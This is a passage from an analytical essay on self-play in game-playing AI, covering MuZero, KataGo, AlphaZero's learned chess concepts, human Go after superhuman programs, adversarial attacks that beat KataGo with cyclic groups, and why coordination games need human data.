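In Go, MuZero was slightly stronger than AlphaZero, although it used 16 residual blocks per evaluation instead of 20. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* states that MuZero achieved this without any knowledge of the rules, but that is true only of its planning. Its training games still took place in a simulator that followed the real rules, supplied the legal moves in the current position and determined the winner. MuZero needed those correct results to learn to predict who would win.

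The inputs also still reflected the designers' understanding of each game. For chess, they increased the history from 8 positions to 100 so that the network could predict draws correctly, since some draws depend on many earlier moves. They also encoded moves separately for chess and shogi, with grids for promotions and, in shogi, for returning captured pieces to the board.

Marcus had predicted that a system for both Atari and board games would probably need more built-in machinery than either kind of program had used. MuZero played both with one basic algorithm and needed less knowledge of the rules than AlphaZero. But it kept the tree search that the 2015 Atari program lacked, and an experiment with Ms. Pac-Man suggests that search helped. DeepMind replaced MuZero's search-based training with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience without planning ahead, and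 kept the network size and amount of training the same. The Q-learning version learned more slowly and reached a much lower score. It also played without search, so the difference combines the effects of search in training and in play. Even so, the experiment supports Marcus's view of search better than his own comparison between Atari and Go does.

### KataGo and the cost of leaving knowledge out

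The matches between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master could not isolate the effect of handcrafted inputs. KataGo, an open-source Go program, provides a cleaner test. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) started it from random play with no human games, but gave it some Go-specific help and several general improvements to AlphaZero's method.

KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, after 19 days on at most 28 GPUs. This took about 1.4 GPU-years, roughly one-fiftieth of the 74 or so that ELF used. Wu then removed one improvement at a time in training runs of about two days.

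| Part removed | Type | Elo points lost | Speed-up from including it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing long and short searches | General | 87 | 1.37 |
| Forced visits and pruned targets | General | 53 | 1.25 |
| Global pooling | General | 176 | 1.60 |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | General | 74 | 1.30 |
| Predicting ownership and score | Go-specific | 190 | 1.65 |
| Go-specific inputs and endgame shortcuts | Go-specific | 161 | 1.55 |

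The general techniques mostly fix weaknesses in AlphaZero's loop. Training the value requires many games, while training the policy requires long searches. KataGo therefore ran a long search on a quarter of its turns and short ones on the rest, and trained only on positions with long searches. It also forced the search to give moves a minimum number of visits, so that a good move wasn't dropped after one bad evaluation. It then removed the extra visits from the training target unless the move had proved good. KataGo also used global pooling, which lets the network combine information from the whole board.

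The Go-specific inputs mark ladders, groups with few liberties (adjacent empty points), and areas that are safe even if their owner keeps passing. The additional training targets are the final score and the owner of each point at the end of the game. If a program loses because it misjudged one corner, the ownership target shows where the mistake was, which the result alone can't do.

Multiplying the factors gives a speed-up of about 3.6 for the general techniques and 2.6 for the Go-specific ones, or 9.1 in total. This calculation is valid only if the improvements work independently, which the experiment did not test. More than a factor of five in the saving over ELF also remains unexplained. Wu suspects that 9.1 is too low because several techniques were still becoming more useful when the short runs ended. Wu also thinks that differences in software and hardware account for some of the rest.

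The distinction between general and Go-specific help is also less clear than the table suggests. Ownership is a concept from Go, but Wu derives from it the general principle that when a result depends on several parts, training a network to predict both the result and its parts should help it learn. The ownership targets need no human judgement, since the rules determine them at the end of each game.

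KataGo's results confirm that knowledge of Go can save a lot of computation, which both Marcus and Sutton would expect. Sutton's claim about the long run is harder to test with two-day experiments. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), which describes attacks on KataGo, reports that KataGo's later networks had trained for over 15,000 GPU-days, about 29 times as many as the original. It is unclear whether the Go-specific inputs still made much difference by then.

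KataGo is also relevant to Marcus's complaint that AlphaZero's built-in structure tied each network to one board size and one set of rules. Wu trained a single network on boards from 9 by 9 to 19 by 19, with varying rules and komi. He made the network this flexible by adding human design, giving it the rules in force as an input and pooling layers that take account of the board's width.

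## Does learning without human games remove human biases?

AlphaGo Zero contained a good deal of human design, but it learned nothing from human games, so it could not copy the mistakes in them. Whether this removed human bias depends on what "bias" means. It can mean a limit on skill, which would keep a program trained on human games near the level of the players it copied. It can mean a blind spot, where the prior gives a good move so little probability that the search never examines it. It can also mean a convention, a habit of always choosing the same move when several are equally good.

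Human biases include limits on skill and blind spots, which lose games, and conventions, which don't. A program that never sees a human game may still settle on conventions of its own, so each kind of bias needs separate evidence.

| Kind of bias | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| Ceiling | Programs that start from human games stop improving at a lower level than otherwise identical programs that start from random play |
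| Blind spot | The search misses a move because of its human-trained prior, and a longer search or a stronger program finds that the move was better |
| Convention | Several training runs settle on different moves and play equally well |

Starting from human games did not limit AlphaGo to human-level play. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human player has reached an Elo rating above 3,900. AlphaGo Master, which started from human games, was rated almost 1,000 points higher. The ratings come from different groups of opponents, so the gap is only a rough guide, but Master was also unbeaten against professionals.

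Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, lost 3–0 to AlphaGo Master in 2017. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes his reaction: "computers tell us that humans are completely wrong". AlphaGo Master had begun by imitating human games, although people sometimes cite his remark in favour of learning without them. Starting from human games could still limit a program to some level far above human strength, but the matches between AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero don't show whether it does.

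### Corner sequences in Go

Go players have spent centuries working out joseki, standard sequences of moves in a corner that give both sides an acceptable result. A program trained on human games may play a joseki because the moves are good or because it is copying people. AlphaGo Zero trained without human games, so it must have learned the joseki it played through self-play.

Silver and colleagues recorded when five joseki common in professional play first appeared during the three-day training run and how often the program played each one. Chance can't explain these discoveries. Even if each turn offered only 300 moves, random play would produce a particular six-move sequence about once in 700 trillion attempts, but the whole run had only 4.9 million games.

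The program's general style also developed in an order familiar from human players. After three hours it focused on capturing stones, much as human beginners do. After 19 hours its games showed the basics of keeping groups alive, building influence and surrounding territory. A game from the 70th hour had several battles at once and ended in a win by half a point.

AlphaGo Zero's preferred corner sequences changed during training. After 10 hours of training, it preferred a weak corner move. After 47 hours, it most often played the 3-3 invasion, in which a player places a stone on the third line from both edges of a corner where the opponent already has a stone. Professionals also played this sequence often, but AlphaGo Zero later preferred a variation they hadn't known.

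AlphaGo Zero rediscovered some human Go knowledge through self-play, used it for a while, and then switched to other moves. Since a program can find some human moves without copying them, a human-like move by a program trained on human games isn't necessarily a sign of bias.

The evidence for bias in the older joseki is weaker. Silver and colleagues show that AlphaGo Zero preferred the new variation, but not how many more games it won as a result. The two variations might be equally good, in which case the program had replaced a human convention with its own. Having a strong program play both sides from each position would test this, though detecting a difference of two percentage points in the winning rate would take about 5,000 games per variation. The five joseki are also only examples, and the paper doesn't report how many other professional sequences the program never played.

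### Move 37 and the human prior

AlphaGo Lee's move 37 against Lee Sedol is the best-known case of a program departing from human practice. The move was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opposing stone to press it towards the edge. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it.

*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* suggests that AlphaGo's unconventional play probably came from learning through self-play with little or no reliance on human games. AlphaGo Zero did learn this way, but AlphaGo Lee had learned its policy from human games and still chose a move to which its own model of human play assigned a probability close to zero.

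The search formula shows how this could happen. If the best alternative has an average result of d, the search first tries a move with prior P when its bonus, c · P · √N, reaches about d. This takes roughly

N = (d / (c · P))²

simulations. With c = 1 and a prior of 0.0001, the wait is about 16 million simulations if d is 0.4, and 1 million if d is 0.1. In a nearly even position, where d might be 0.02, it falls to some tens of thousands. At AlphaGo Zero's speed of about 4,000 simulations per second, a minute of thinking would be enough for the last case but not for the other two. AlphaGo Lee ran on different hardware and may have used a different c, so these numbers give only a sense of scale. A c of 5, for example, would make each wait 25 times shorter.

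Once the search has tried a move, the evaluation matters more than the prior. If the move looks better than the alternatives, the search returns to it even with almost no bonus. If it looks 0.2 worse, the search doesn't return to it until the bonus makes up the difference. The first visit also halves the bonus, so with a prior of 0.0001 this takes about another 16 million simulations.

Move 37 paid off late in the game, so AlphaGo had to recognise early that the resulting position was good. Its value network, which had learned from self-play, probably helped. If so, AlphaGo overcame a human prior partly because it had another source of judgement. A program that also evaluated positions as humans do might have tried the move once and dropped it.

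A very low prior can still keep the search from ever trying a move in practice. If the prior is one in a million and another move leads by 0.1 in estimated value, the first visit takes about 10 billion simulations. Two unlikely moves in a row are even harder to find. If the second has a prior of 0.002 and must overcome the same lead, about 2,500 simulations must pass through the first before the search tries the second.

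Move 37 therefore shows that a human prior doesn't always prevent a program from finding an unusual move. It doesn't show how often AlphaGo missed such moves, because the game record doesn't include moves that the search never examined. One could estimate this by running much longer searches with flattened priors on positions from AlphaGo Lee's games and counting the better moves that the original search missed. The AlphaGo papers report no such count. Self-play can also push a good move's prior towards zero, so the same test on AlphaGo Zero would show whether dropping human games reduced the number of missed moves or only changed which ones were missed.

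### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

The evidence on conventions is better for chess, because DeepMind trained AlphaZero several times from different random parameters. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues examined what the network learned and compared its openings with five centuries of human games.

McGrath and colleagues first looked for human concepts in the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. The concepts included king safety, piece mobility and whether a player could capture the opponent's queen. Some came from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, and the researchers programmed another 116 themselves. For each concept, they fitted a weighted sum of the activations to up to 100,000 positions from human games, then tested it on new positions. They kept this predictor simple so that its accuracy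 would depend on the concept already being present in the activations rather than on the predictor computing it.

Many concepts became easy to predict from AlphaZero's activations as training went on. From step 64,000 of a million onwards, activations halfway through the network explained more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. McGrath and colleagues also estimated how much each type of piece contributed to AlphaZero's evaluations, and after 128,000 steps the values were close to those that people teach beginners. AlphaZero learned the value of material first and the importance of mobility and king safety later. A second training run developed the concepts in much the same way, so they probably reflect chess itself more than chance events in one run.

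This method can find only concepts that people have already defined, which limits its use as a test for human bias. It also measures only correlation. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their predictors can't show whether the network uses king safety, for instance, or another quantity that usually rises and falls with it. Some concepts, especially those about pawns, were hard to predict, possibly because the predictors could use only a small part of the activations.

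### Openings in chess

The variety of opening moves changed in opposite directions over time for AlphaZero and for people. McGrath and colleagues measured the variety of White's first moves by their entropy, which is higher when choices are spread more evenly over more moves. An entropy of b bits corresponds to choosing evenly among 2ᵇ moves.

| First moves of | Entropy in bits | Equivalent number of equally likely moves |
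|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero before training | 4.32 | 20 |
| AlphaZero after training, three runs | 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 | About 7 to 8 |
| Human games, 1400–1800 | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| Top human games, end of the 20th century | 1.87 | 3.7 |

In the earliest recorded games, White almost always began by moving the king's pawn two squares. Players added other first moves over the centuries, whereas AlphaZero started with all 20 possible ones and dropped most of them. Shortly after 25,000 training steps, it quickly adopted two that people also favour: moving the king's pawn or the queen's pawn two squares. The early players had found a good move, but they were biased in neglecting other good ones. Later players corrected much of this bias without a program's help.

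The early human figure comes from only 135 games. AlphaZero's final entropy overstates the variety it would show in serious play, because the training games included random noise and some randomly drawn moves. The opposite trends are more reliable than the difference between the final figures.

The most direct evidence of a convention comes from the Ruy Lopez, an old opening in which White's bishop attacks the knight that defends Black's central pawn. Black can challenge the bishop with a pawn or play the Berlin Defence, which brings out the other knight. McGrath and colleagues report the probabilities that AlphaZero's network assigned to these replies at the end of four training runs.

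| Black's reply | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn challenges the bishop | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |
| Berlin Defence | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |

All four AlphaZero runs used the same rules and no human games, yet two strongly preferred one reply and two the other. McGrath and colleagues find this unsurprising, since chess theorists see no major difference between the replies. Each run still learned a convention, and chance during training apparently determined which one.

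Human players also seem to have misjudged this opening. For a long time, they considered the Berlin Defence slightly worse for Black than the pawn move. Then Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who co-wrote the paper, championed it at the highest level, and it became fashionable. Someone who had seen only Run 2 might have concluded that AlphaZero had exposed a human error, while Run 1 alone would have seemed to confirm the traditional view. Similarly, if a single run of AlphaGo Zero favours a new joseki, it is unclear whether human players had misjudged the old ones.

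### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the network for concepts that were new to people but that people could learn. They didn't specify these concepts in advance, because looking for human concepts in AlphaZero can't reveal what people have missed.

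"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" treats a concept as a direction in the network's activations that separates the line of play AlphaZero chose from worse lines it had considered. To check that a concept was teachable, the researchers trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, and kept the concept if the weaker version then agreed more often with the full program in other positions of the same kind. To check that a concept was novel, they compared the network's activations on AlphaZero's games with those on human games, and kept concepts that fitted AlphaZero's games better.

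In a teaching experiment, four grandmasters then each solved a set of chess puzzles, studied AlphaZero's answers to puzzles based on the selected concepts, and tried new ones. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first set. Schut and colleagues suggest that people learn to associate certain ideas with certain kinds of position, and that AlphaZero combines ideas more freely because it never acquired these habits.

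The sample was only four grandmasters. If each had been equally likely to do better or worse by chance, all four would still have improved one time in 16. Players may also improve because they get used to the type of puzzle. The correct answers were AlphaZero's own choices, so a higher score shows that the grandmasters had learned to predict AlphaZero better. It is not yet known whether this would help them win more games.

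Even if the grandmasters did learn something new, the experiment doesn't show that AlphaZero found it because it trained without human games. A program that started from human games and then improved through self-play might have learned the same concepts. Applying Schut and colleagues' method to both kinds of program and comparing the results could test this. AlphaZero also searches many more positions than a person can, so people may have missed some ideas because they are hard to calculate rather than because of bias.

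### How professional Go changed

If tradition had kept professional Go players from good moves, their play should have improved once strong programs showed them alternatives. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, using more than 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate the chance of winning after each human move and after the move the program would have chosen, and treated a smaller difference as a better decision.

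Professional Go players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more novel moves, which earlier game records did not contain in the same situation, and these became associated with better decisions. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* describes a remarkable increase in opening innovation, along with better moves, between 2018 and 2021.

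*Computers and chess masters* describes a similar study by Choi and colleagues. Decision quality had been fairly stable until a free Go program based on deep learning came out in early 2017. Decision quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

A sudden rise in the quality of professionals' moves after a long period of stability suggests that they had been stuck on some points. Gradual progress in human understanding would not explain the rise well, or why new moves in particular became better. A rise would also be expected if some traditional moves had been mistakes rather than just conventions, since replacing one good move with another would hardly change the estimated chance of winning.

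One objection is that a program graded the moves. Professionals who study with programs learn to play like them, so their scores will rise even where the programs are wrong. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* hypothesizes that people copied the programs' solutions and passed them on. This would explain why human moves have agreed much more often with those of an AlphaGo Zero-like program since 2017. Players who copy programs can still really improve, but copying makes the program's estimates a less independent measure of improvement. Results against opponents who had not studied with programs would be a better measure.

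Human play had also been moving towards the programs' choices long before anyone could copy a program. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that agreement had been growing over 300 years of recorded games. This seems to conflict with the stable quality that Choi and colleagues found before 2017, but agreement and quality are different measures, and the two studies may cover different periods. Either way, professionals were not completely stuck, and they might have found some of the new moves without the programs' help.

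Other changes, such as more practice or better training, could also have contributed to the improvement. Shin and colleagues addressed this in a separate study of Go players in the Korean Army, who could not use the programs while others could. *Computers and chess masters* reports that the army players did not improve significantly, while their peers did. This makes general progress in Go a less likely explanation. But the army players may also have had less time to study, and a small group can improve without the change reaching statistical significance.

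These studies also provide little evidence about how removing human games from training affects a program. They compare people before and after they had access to strong programs, regardless of what those programs had learned from. The free program that Choi and colleagues use to date the change appeared months before DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero's method in October 2017. Professionals may therefore have begun to correct their habits using a program that had learned from human games.

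## What weaknesses does self-play produce of its own?

The same network guided both sides in each of AlphaGo Zero's self-play games, so a mistake may go unexploited throughout training. Professional Go players could correct some of their habits because they saw programs play moves that their human opponents didn't, but AlphaGo Zero had no outside player to learn from.

### How self-play can confirm a mistake

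Suppose the value network rates a certain shape as safe, although the opponent could capture it with several accurate moves. The shape appears in one self-play game in 10,000, and the opponent finds the capture only one time in 100, because its searches also rate the shape as safe. A pool of 500,000 recent games then contains about 50 examples of the shape, and on average fewer than one of them ends in a capture. The shape survives in almost every example, so training reinforces the network's mistake. Playing more games adds examples but leaves the proportion the same. The noise at the root sometimes leads the program to try the first attacking move, but the capture fails unless the program also finds the remaining moves.

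When strong play avoids a position altogether, no game result corrects the network's evaluation of it.

*ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma et al., 2019) describes a mild case of this feedback in Facebook's replication of AlphaZero. Early in training, the network overestimated White's chances, so Black resigned too soon and the games became less varied. The team corrected for this by training the network on equal numbers of games won by Black and by White. Ratings based on self-play can also hide a decline. When the team compared each version only with the one before it, strength seemed to rise fairly steadily, but a tournament between all the versions revealed a period when the program became weaker.

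Idealised forms of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can exploit. But the classic version requires the learner to find the best reply to its past play at every step, which no program can do in Go. A real program is limited to the replies its search finds, so self-play tends to remove the easy exploits and leave the ones that are hard for the program itself to find.

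### The attack on KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues looked for such exploits by training a program solely to beat KataGo. The attacker started from random play and faced a frozen copy of KataGo. It trained only on its own moves because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than copy it.

The attacker's search predicted the opponent's replies with KataGo's policy network, rather than with its own network as in ordinary self-play, so it could look for moves that KataGo would answer badly. Wang and colleagues let the attacker run KataGo's network on any position but not read the network's parameters. The attacker started as a random player and would have lost every game to the finished KataGo, so it first played against early versions. As its win rate rose, it faced stronger versions, and then versions that used more search.

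The first attacker exploited a loophole in the scoring by leaving a few stones inside KataGo's territory. Under Tromp-Taylor rules, that territory didn't count until KataGo captured the stones. KataGo passed too early, the attacker passed as well, and the game ended with the attacker ahead. The attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and its training took 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

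They trained a second attacker against this protected version, using about 14% of KataGo's training computation, and it found a much more serious fault. According to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attacker forms a small group of stones, which KataGo surrounds with a ring of stones known as a cyclic group. The attacker then surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but does not respond to the threat before the attacker captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

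The table shows the second attacker's results against KataGo without the passing rule. The attacker ran 600 simulations per move.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games won by the attacker | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

With 4,096 simulations, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, yet it loses to the attacker, which loses to amateurs. Elo ratings can't represent a circle like this, because they rank every player on a single scale.

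### Why more search helps only partly

KataGo's search can detect the danger if it follows the attack until the ring is captured. But the network evaluates the ring as safe, so it is unlikely to give the attacking moves high priors. When the search does try one of them, the network again evaluates the ring as safe in the resulting position.

Suppose each attacking move receives 1% of the visits in its position. A line with two such moves then gets one simulation in 10,000, a line with three gets one in a million, and a line with four gets one in 100 million. Finding the capture one attacking move earlier would take 100 times as many simulations. The real percentages vary, but this explains how KataGo could run 10 million simulations and still miss the danger until it was too late to save the ring.

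More search made KataGo's evaluations of the decisive positions more accurate and lowered the attacker's win rate. But 10 million simulations take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

### Other programs and human attackers

Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, another AlphaGo Zero-style program, and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates understate how widespread the fault is. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and co-author of the paper, studied the attacker's games and learned to carry out the attack himself. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on the KGS server, and won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would almost never lose. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each ran 100,000 simulations per move, and other players have used the attack against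 ELF OpenGo, Sai and Tencent's FineArt.

An experienced Go player commenting on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* explains why the human attack transfers better to other programs. All the current neural-network programs badly misjudge the same final positions, but they choose differently among nearly equal moves earlier in the game. The trained attacker has memorised KataGo's particular choices, so another program may disrupt the attack by chance when it plays a different move. Human attackers leave the opponent fewer ways to escape. On this account, the fault is unlikely to come from an accident in one training run, because all the programs share it.

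### Attempts to repair the fault

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from cyclic positions, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. This worked against the original attacker, which KataGo beat in 94% of games without search by May 2023, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. But with more training, the attacker could beat the new network too.

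Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained new attackers against later versions of KataGo and tested two other defences. In the table, the May 2023 results come from Wang and colleagues, and the 27% comes from *Adversarial policies in Go*.

| Defended program | New attack | Defender's simulations per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
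| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | Cyclic, by the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | Cyclic, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
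| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | Cyclic, by a separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Program with a vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which doesn't use a ring, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. The rule against repeating a position then prevents it from recapturing, so one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network has an input that marks the moves this rule forbids.

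For the nine-round defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the updated KataGo. With moderate search, KataGo learned to beat nearly all the attackers it had already faced. A separately trained attacker still won 81% of games at 512 simulations, using less than 5% as much training computation as KataGo. It won 4% at 4,096 simulations, so the defence made the attack harder, at least for that attacker.

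The new attacks change the size of the ring, its position or the stones inside it. People find these differences minor, but the network does not generalise well from one version to the next. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about these experiments, a KataGo developer points out that the number of possible cyclic situations is combinatorially large. The network has to learn the general rule or see examples of nearly all of them, because an attacker needs only one that still works.

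For the last defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that its convolutional layers learn a local way of judging whether a group is alive, which fails on large groups. The transformer was trained entirely on its own self-play games until it reached about the level of top human players. A retrained attacker still won 78% of games against it, so the fault can occur without convolution.

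Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause. A player that faces only opponents with the same strength and reasoning may have too little incentive to explore. But their experiments can't rule out a more general weakness of deep learning, because all the networks they trained learned through self-play.

It is uncertain how much of the fault remains. The newest network in their experiments dates from May 2024, and KataGo is still improving, according to its release notes for version 1.16.5. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (December 2025) still listed attacks on KataGo among the known imperfections of AlphaZero-style programs.

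### Ladders

AlphaGo Zero learned about ladders late, although human beginners learn them early. In a ladder, one player threatens to capture a group, the other escapes by adding a stone, and the first player threatens it again. The chase runs diagonally across the board until the group is captured at the edge or reaches a friendly stone that saves it. A person can follow the diagonal by eye, but a search has to work through the moves one by one.

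ELF OpenGo never fully mastered ladders. Tian and colleagues tested it on 100 ladder positions throughout a training run of about 20 million games. Its ladder play generally improved, but each time they reduced the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the network, it got worse and then recovered. Raising the search from 1,600 to 6,400 simulations reduced the mistakes but didn't eliminate them.

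The fault also appeared in games against people. An earlier version of ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. In some of these games, its estimated chance of winning suddenly dropped, revealing weaknesses that included misreading ladders, a mistake that a beginner would recognise. The professionals couldn't hold on to the advantage this gave them.

Tian and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks are poorly suited to ladders and memorise particular cases instead. Self-play might make this worse, because once both sides recognise most ladders, they have little reason to play out the losing ones, which leaves fewer examples to learn from. The experiments did not separate these explanations. KataGo's ladder inputs avoid much of the difficulty, but developers can add such inputs only for problems they already know about.

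### Nim

No one knows the best move in every Go position, so it is hard to measure how much a network has failed to learn. Nim, by contrast, has a complete and simple solution. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. When the heap sizes are written in binary, one above another, the player to move loses against best play if every column has an even number of ones, and otherwise has a winning move.

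With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the units column has five ones, the twos and fours columns have two each, and the eights column has one. Removing the whole heap of nine leaves an even number in every column, so this move wins.

Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. With five heaps, the value network learned to identify the winner in about 90% of positions. With six, its accuracy was just over 60%, and with seven it was close to the 50% expected from guessing. The seven-heap program's rating against its own earlier versions still rose for a while, although its network had learned almost nothing about correct play in general.

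More search didn't always help. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven counters from the largest heap. The policy gave a probability of 97.4% to taking eight, which loses, and the search failed to find the right move in more than four million simulations. It had tried that move once in the first 64 simulations, so the move's low prior can't fully explain the failure. The value network probably also misjudged the resulting position.

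Zhou and Riis ran two further experiments to find out whether the network or self-play was the cause. In the first, they replaced the network with tables that stored a separate policy and value for each of the 3,840 positions in five-heap Nim. The policy table became about twice as accurate as the policy network. In the second, they gave each player separate heaps, so that the best strategy was always to take one counter. A network of the original type learned this strategy within ten rounds of training.

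They conclude that the main difficulty is parity, whether a number is odd or even. Changing one counter can reverse the winner, so a network can't get an approximately correct answer from most of the board. The comparison with tables is good evidence for this, but the second experiment is weaker evidence because taking one counter every time is a very easy strategy to learn. Self-play seems to be part of the cause too. The tables could represent perfect play, yet they reached only about 80% accuracy, and the value table did no better than the value network. The program was also small, with at most 100 simulations per move in training, so the experiments don't show that a larger one would fail too.

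Zhou and Riis distinguish a champion, which gets the best possible result against any opponent from the normal starting position, from an expert, which plays correctly in every legal position. A champion could still misplay positions that it can always avoid. KataGo's fault is more serious, because the attacker starts from an empty board and leads KataGo into a position it misplays. KataGo is superhuman against ordinary opponents, but it is not even a champion in this sense.

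### Would human games have exposed these faults?

The programs did not copy any of these faults from humans. Beginners understand ladders, and people can easily learn to defend against the cyclic attack. This suggests that human games might have taught the programs something that self-play did not, but whether they would have helped may differ between ladders and cyclic groups.

Human games contain many ladders, so they could probably have taught AlphaGo Zero about ladders earlier. They might not have helped with large rings. A strong player who sees that a ring is in danger will save it, so records of good games may mostly show rings surviving. A network trained on these records could learn to treat rings as safe, just as it could from self-play.

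Ordinary games against people didn't expose the fault quickly either. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of no one who exploited the weakness before their attack. Once people knew what to look for, online players went looking for it and found new cyclic positions, some of which KataGo's developers added to its training.

Tseng and colleagues also mention another group's network, which combined convolution with a transformer and learned by imitation instead of self-play. It handled cyclic positions better than a convolutional network of similar size but still misjudged some of them, which suggests that imitation doesn't automatically remove the fault. However, existing programs may have generated many of the games the network imitated, so it could have learned the mistake from them.

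Programs that imitate people also have gaps in their training, because they learn only from positions that people reach. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes several attacks on models that predict the next move in a game. One attack chooses the legal move after which the model is most likely to reply illegally. Another, from earlier work, chooses the legal move that the model rates least likely, to lead it into unfamiliar positions. Image classifiers, which typically learn from pictures that people have labelled, also remain vulnerable to small changes to an image designed to fool them.

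A fair test would train the same kind of attacker against two programs that differ only in whether they started from human games, and compare how much training each attack needed. If self-play lacks variety rather than human knowledge, other programs could also supply that variety. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a population of different strategies, which might find attacks like the cyclic one and correct the weakness without human games. They have not yet tested this in Go.

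## In which games does self-play still need human data?

KataGo's flaws arose because its self-play fell short of the ideal, which would leave opponents nothing to exploit. In games where players share some interests, even ideal self-play can produce a program that plays badly with people, because it doesn't show the program how human partners behave. Human data can. Human data has also helped in some purely competitive games, by guiding programs to strategies they would be unlikely to find by themselves. Other competitive games, including Go, have not needed it for either purpose.

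### Two drivers on a road

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only their own. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least a certain average result, called the value of the game, against every opponent. If the game is balanced, the player therefore won't lose on average, as Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. A game may have several equilibria, but they all give the same guarantee, so it doesn't matter which one self-play finds. AlphaZero's training runs could therefore lead to different preferred replies to the Ruy Lopez without any harm.

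Suppose two players simultaneously choose left or right. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. A player who picks each side half the time will break even on average, including against someone who always picks right.

Now suppose the players are drivers coming towards each other, and both get 1 point if they choose the same side and 0 if they don't. Both driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is both driving on the right. A program that starts by choosing left 51% of the time earns 0.51 from left and 0.49 from right when it plays a copy of itself. Training therefore makes left more likely, which makes left even more rewarding, until the program always drives on the left. It then always scores 1 with its copy, but its score with a human who drives on the right has fallen from 0.49 to 0.

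More self-play can't correct this, because the rules don't determine which side of the road people use. Watching one human driver would be enough to correct it. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives the similar example of a self-driving car at a four-way stop, which has to follow the human convention instead of its own solution.

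A partner's mistakes matter too. In a zero-sum game, a program that plans for the opponent's best reply does at least as well when the opponent plays a worse one. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, contrast this with a small game in which both players receive the same reward. The program chooses a branch worth 8 points if its partner makes the right move, but the partner makes the wrong one and both get 1 point, the worst result in the game.

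Self-play can work well in games with more than two players. It has done so in six-player poker, where it has no theoretical guarantee of success but players have little opportunity to cooperate.

### Diplomacy from scratch

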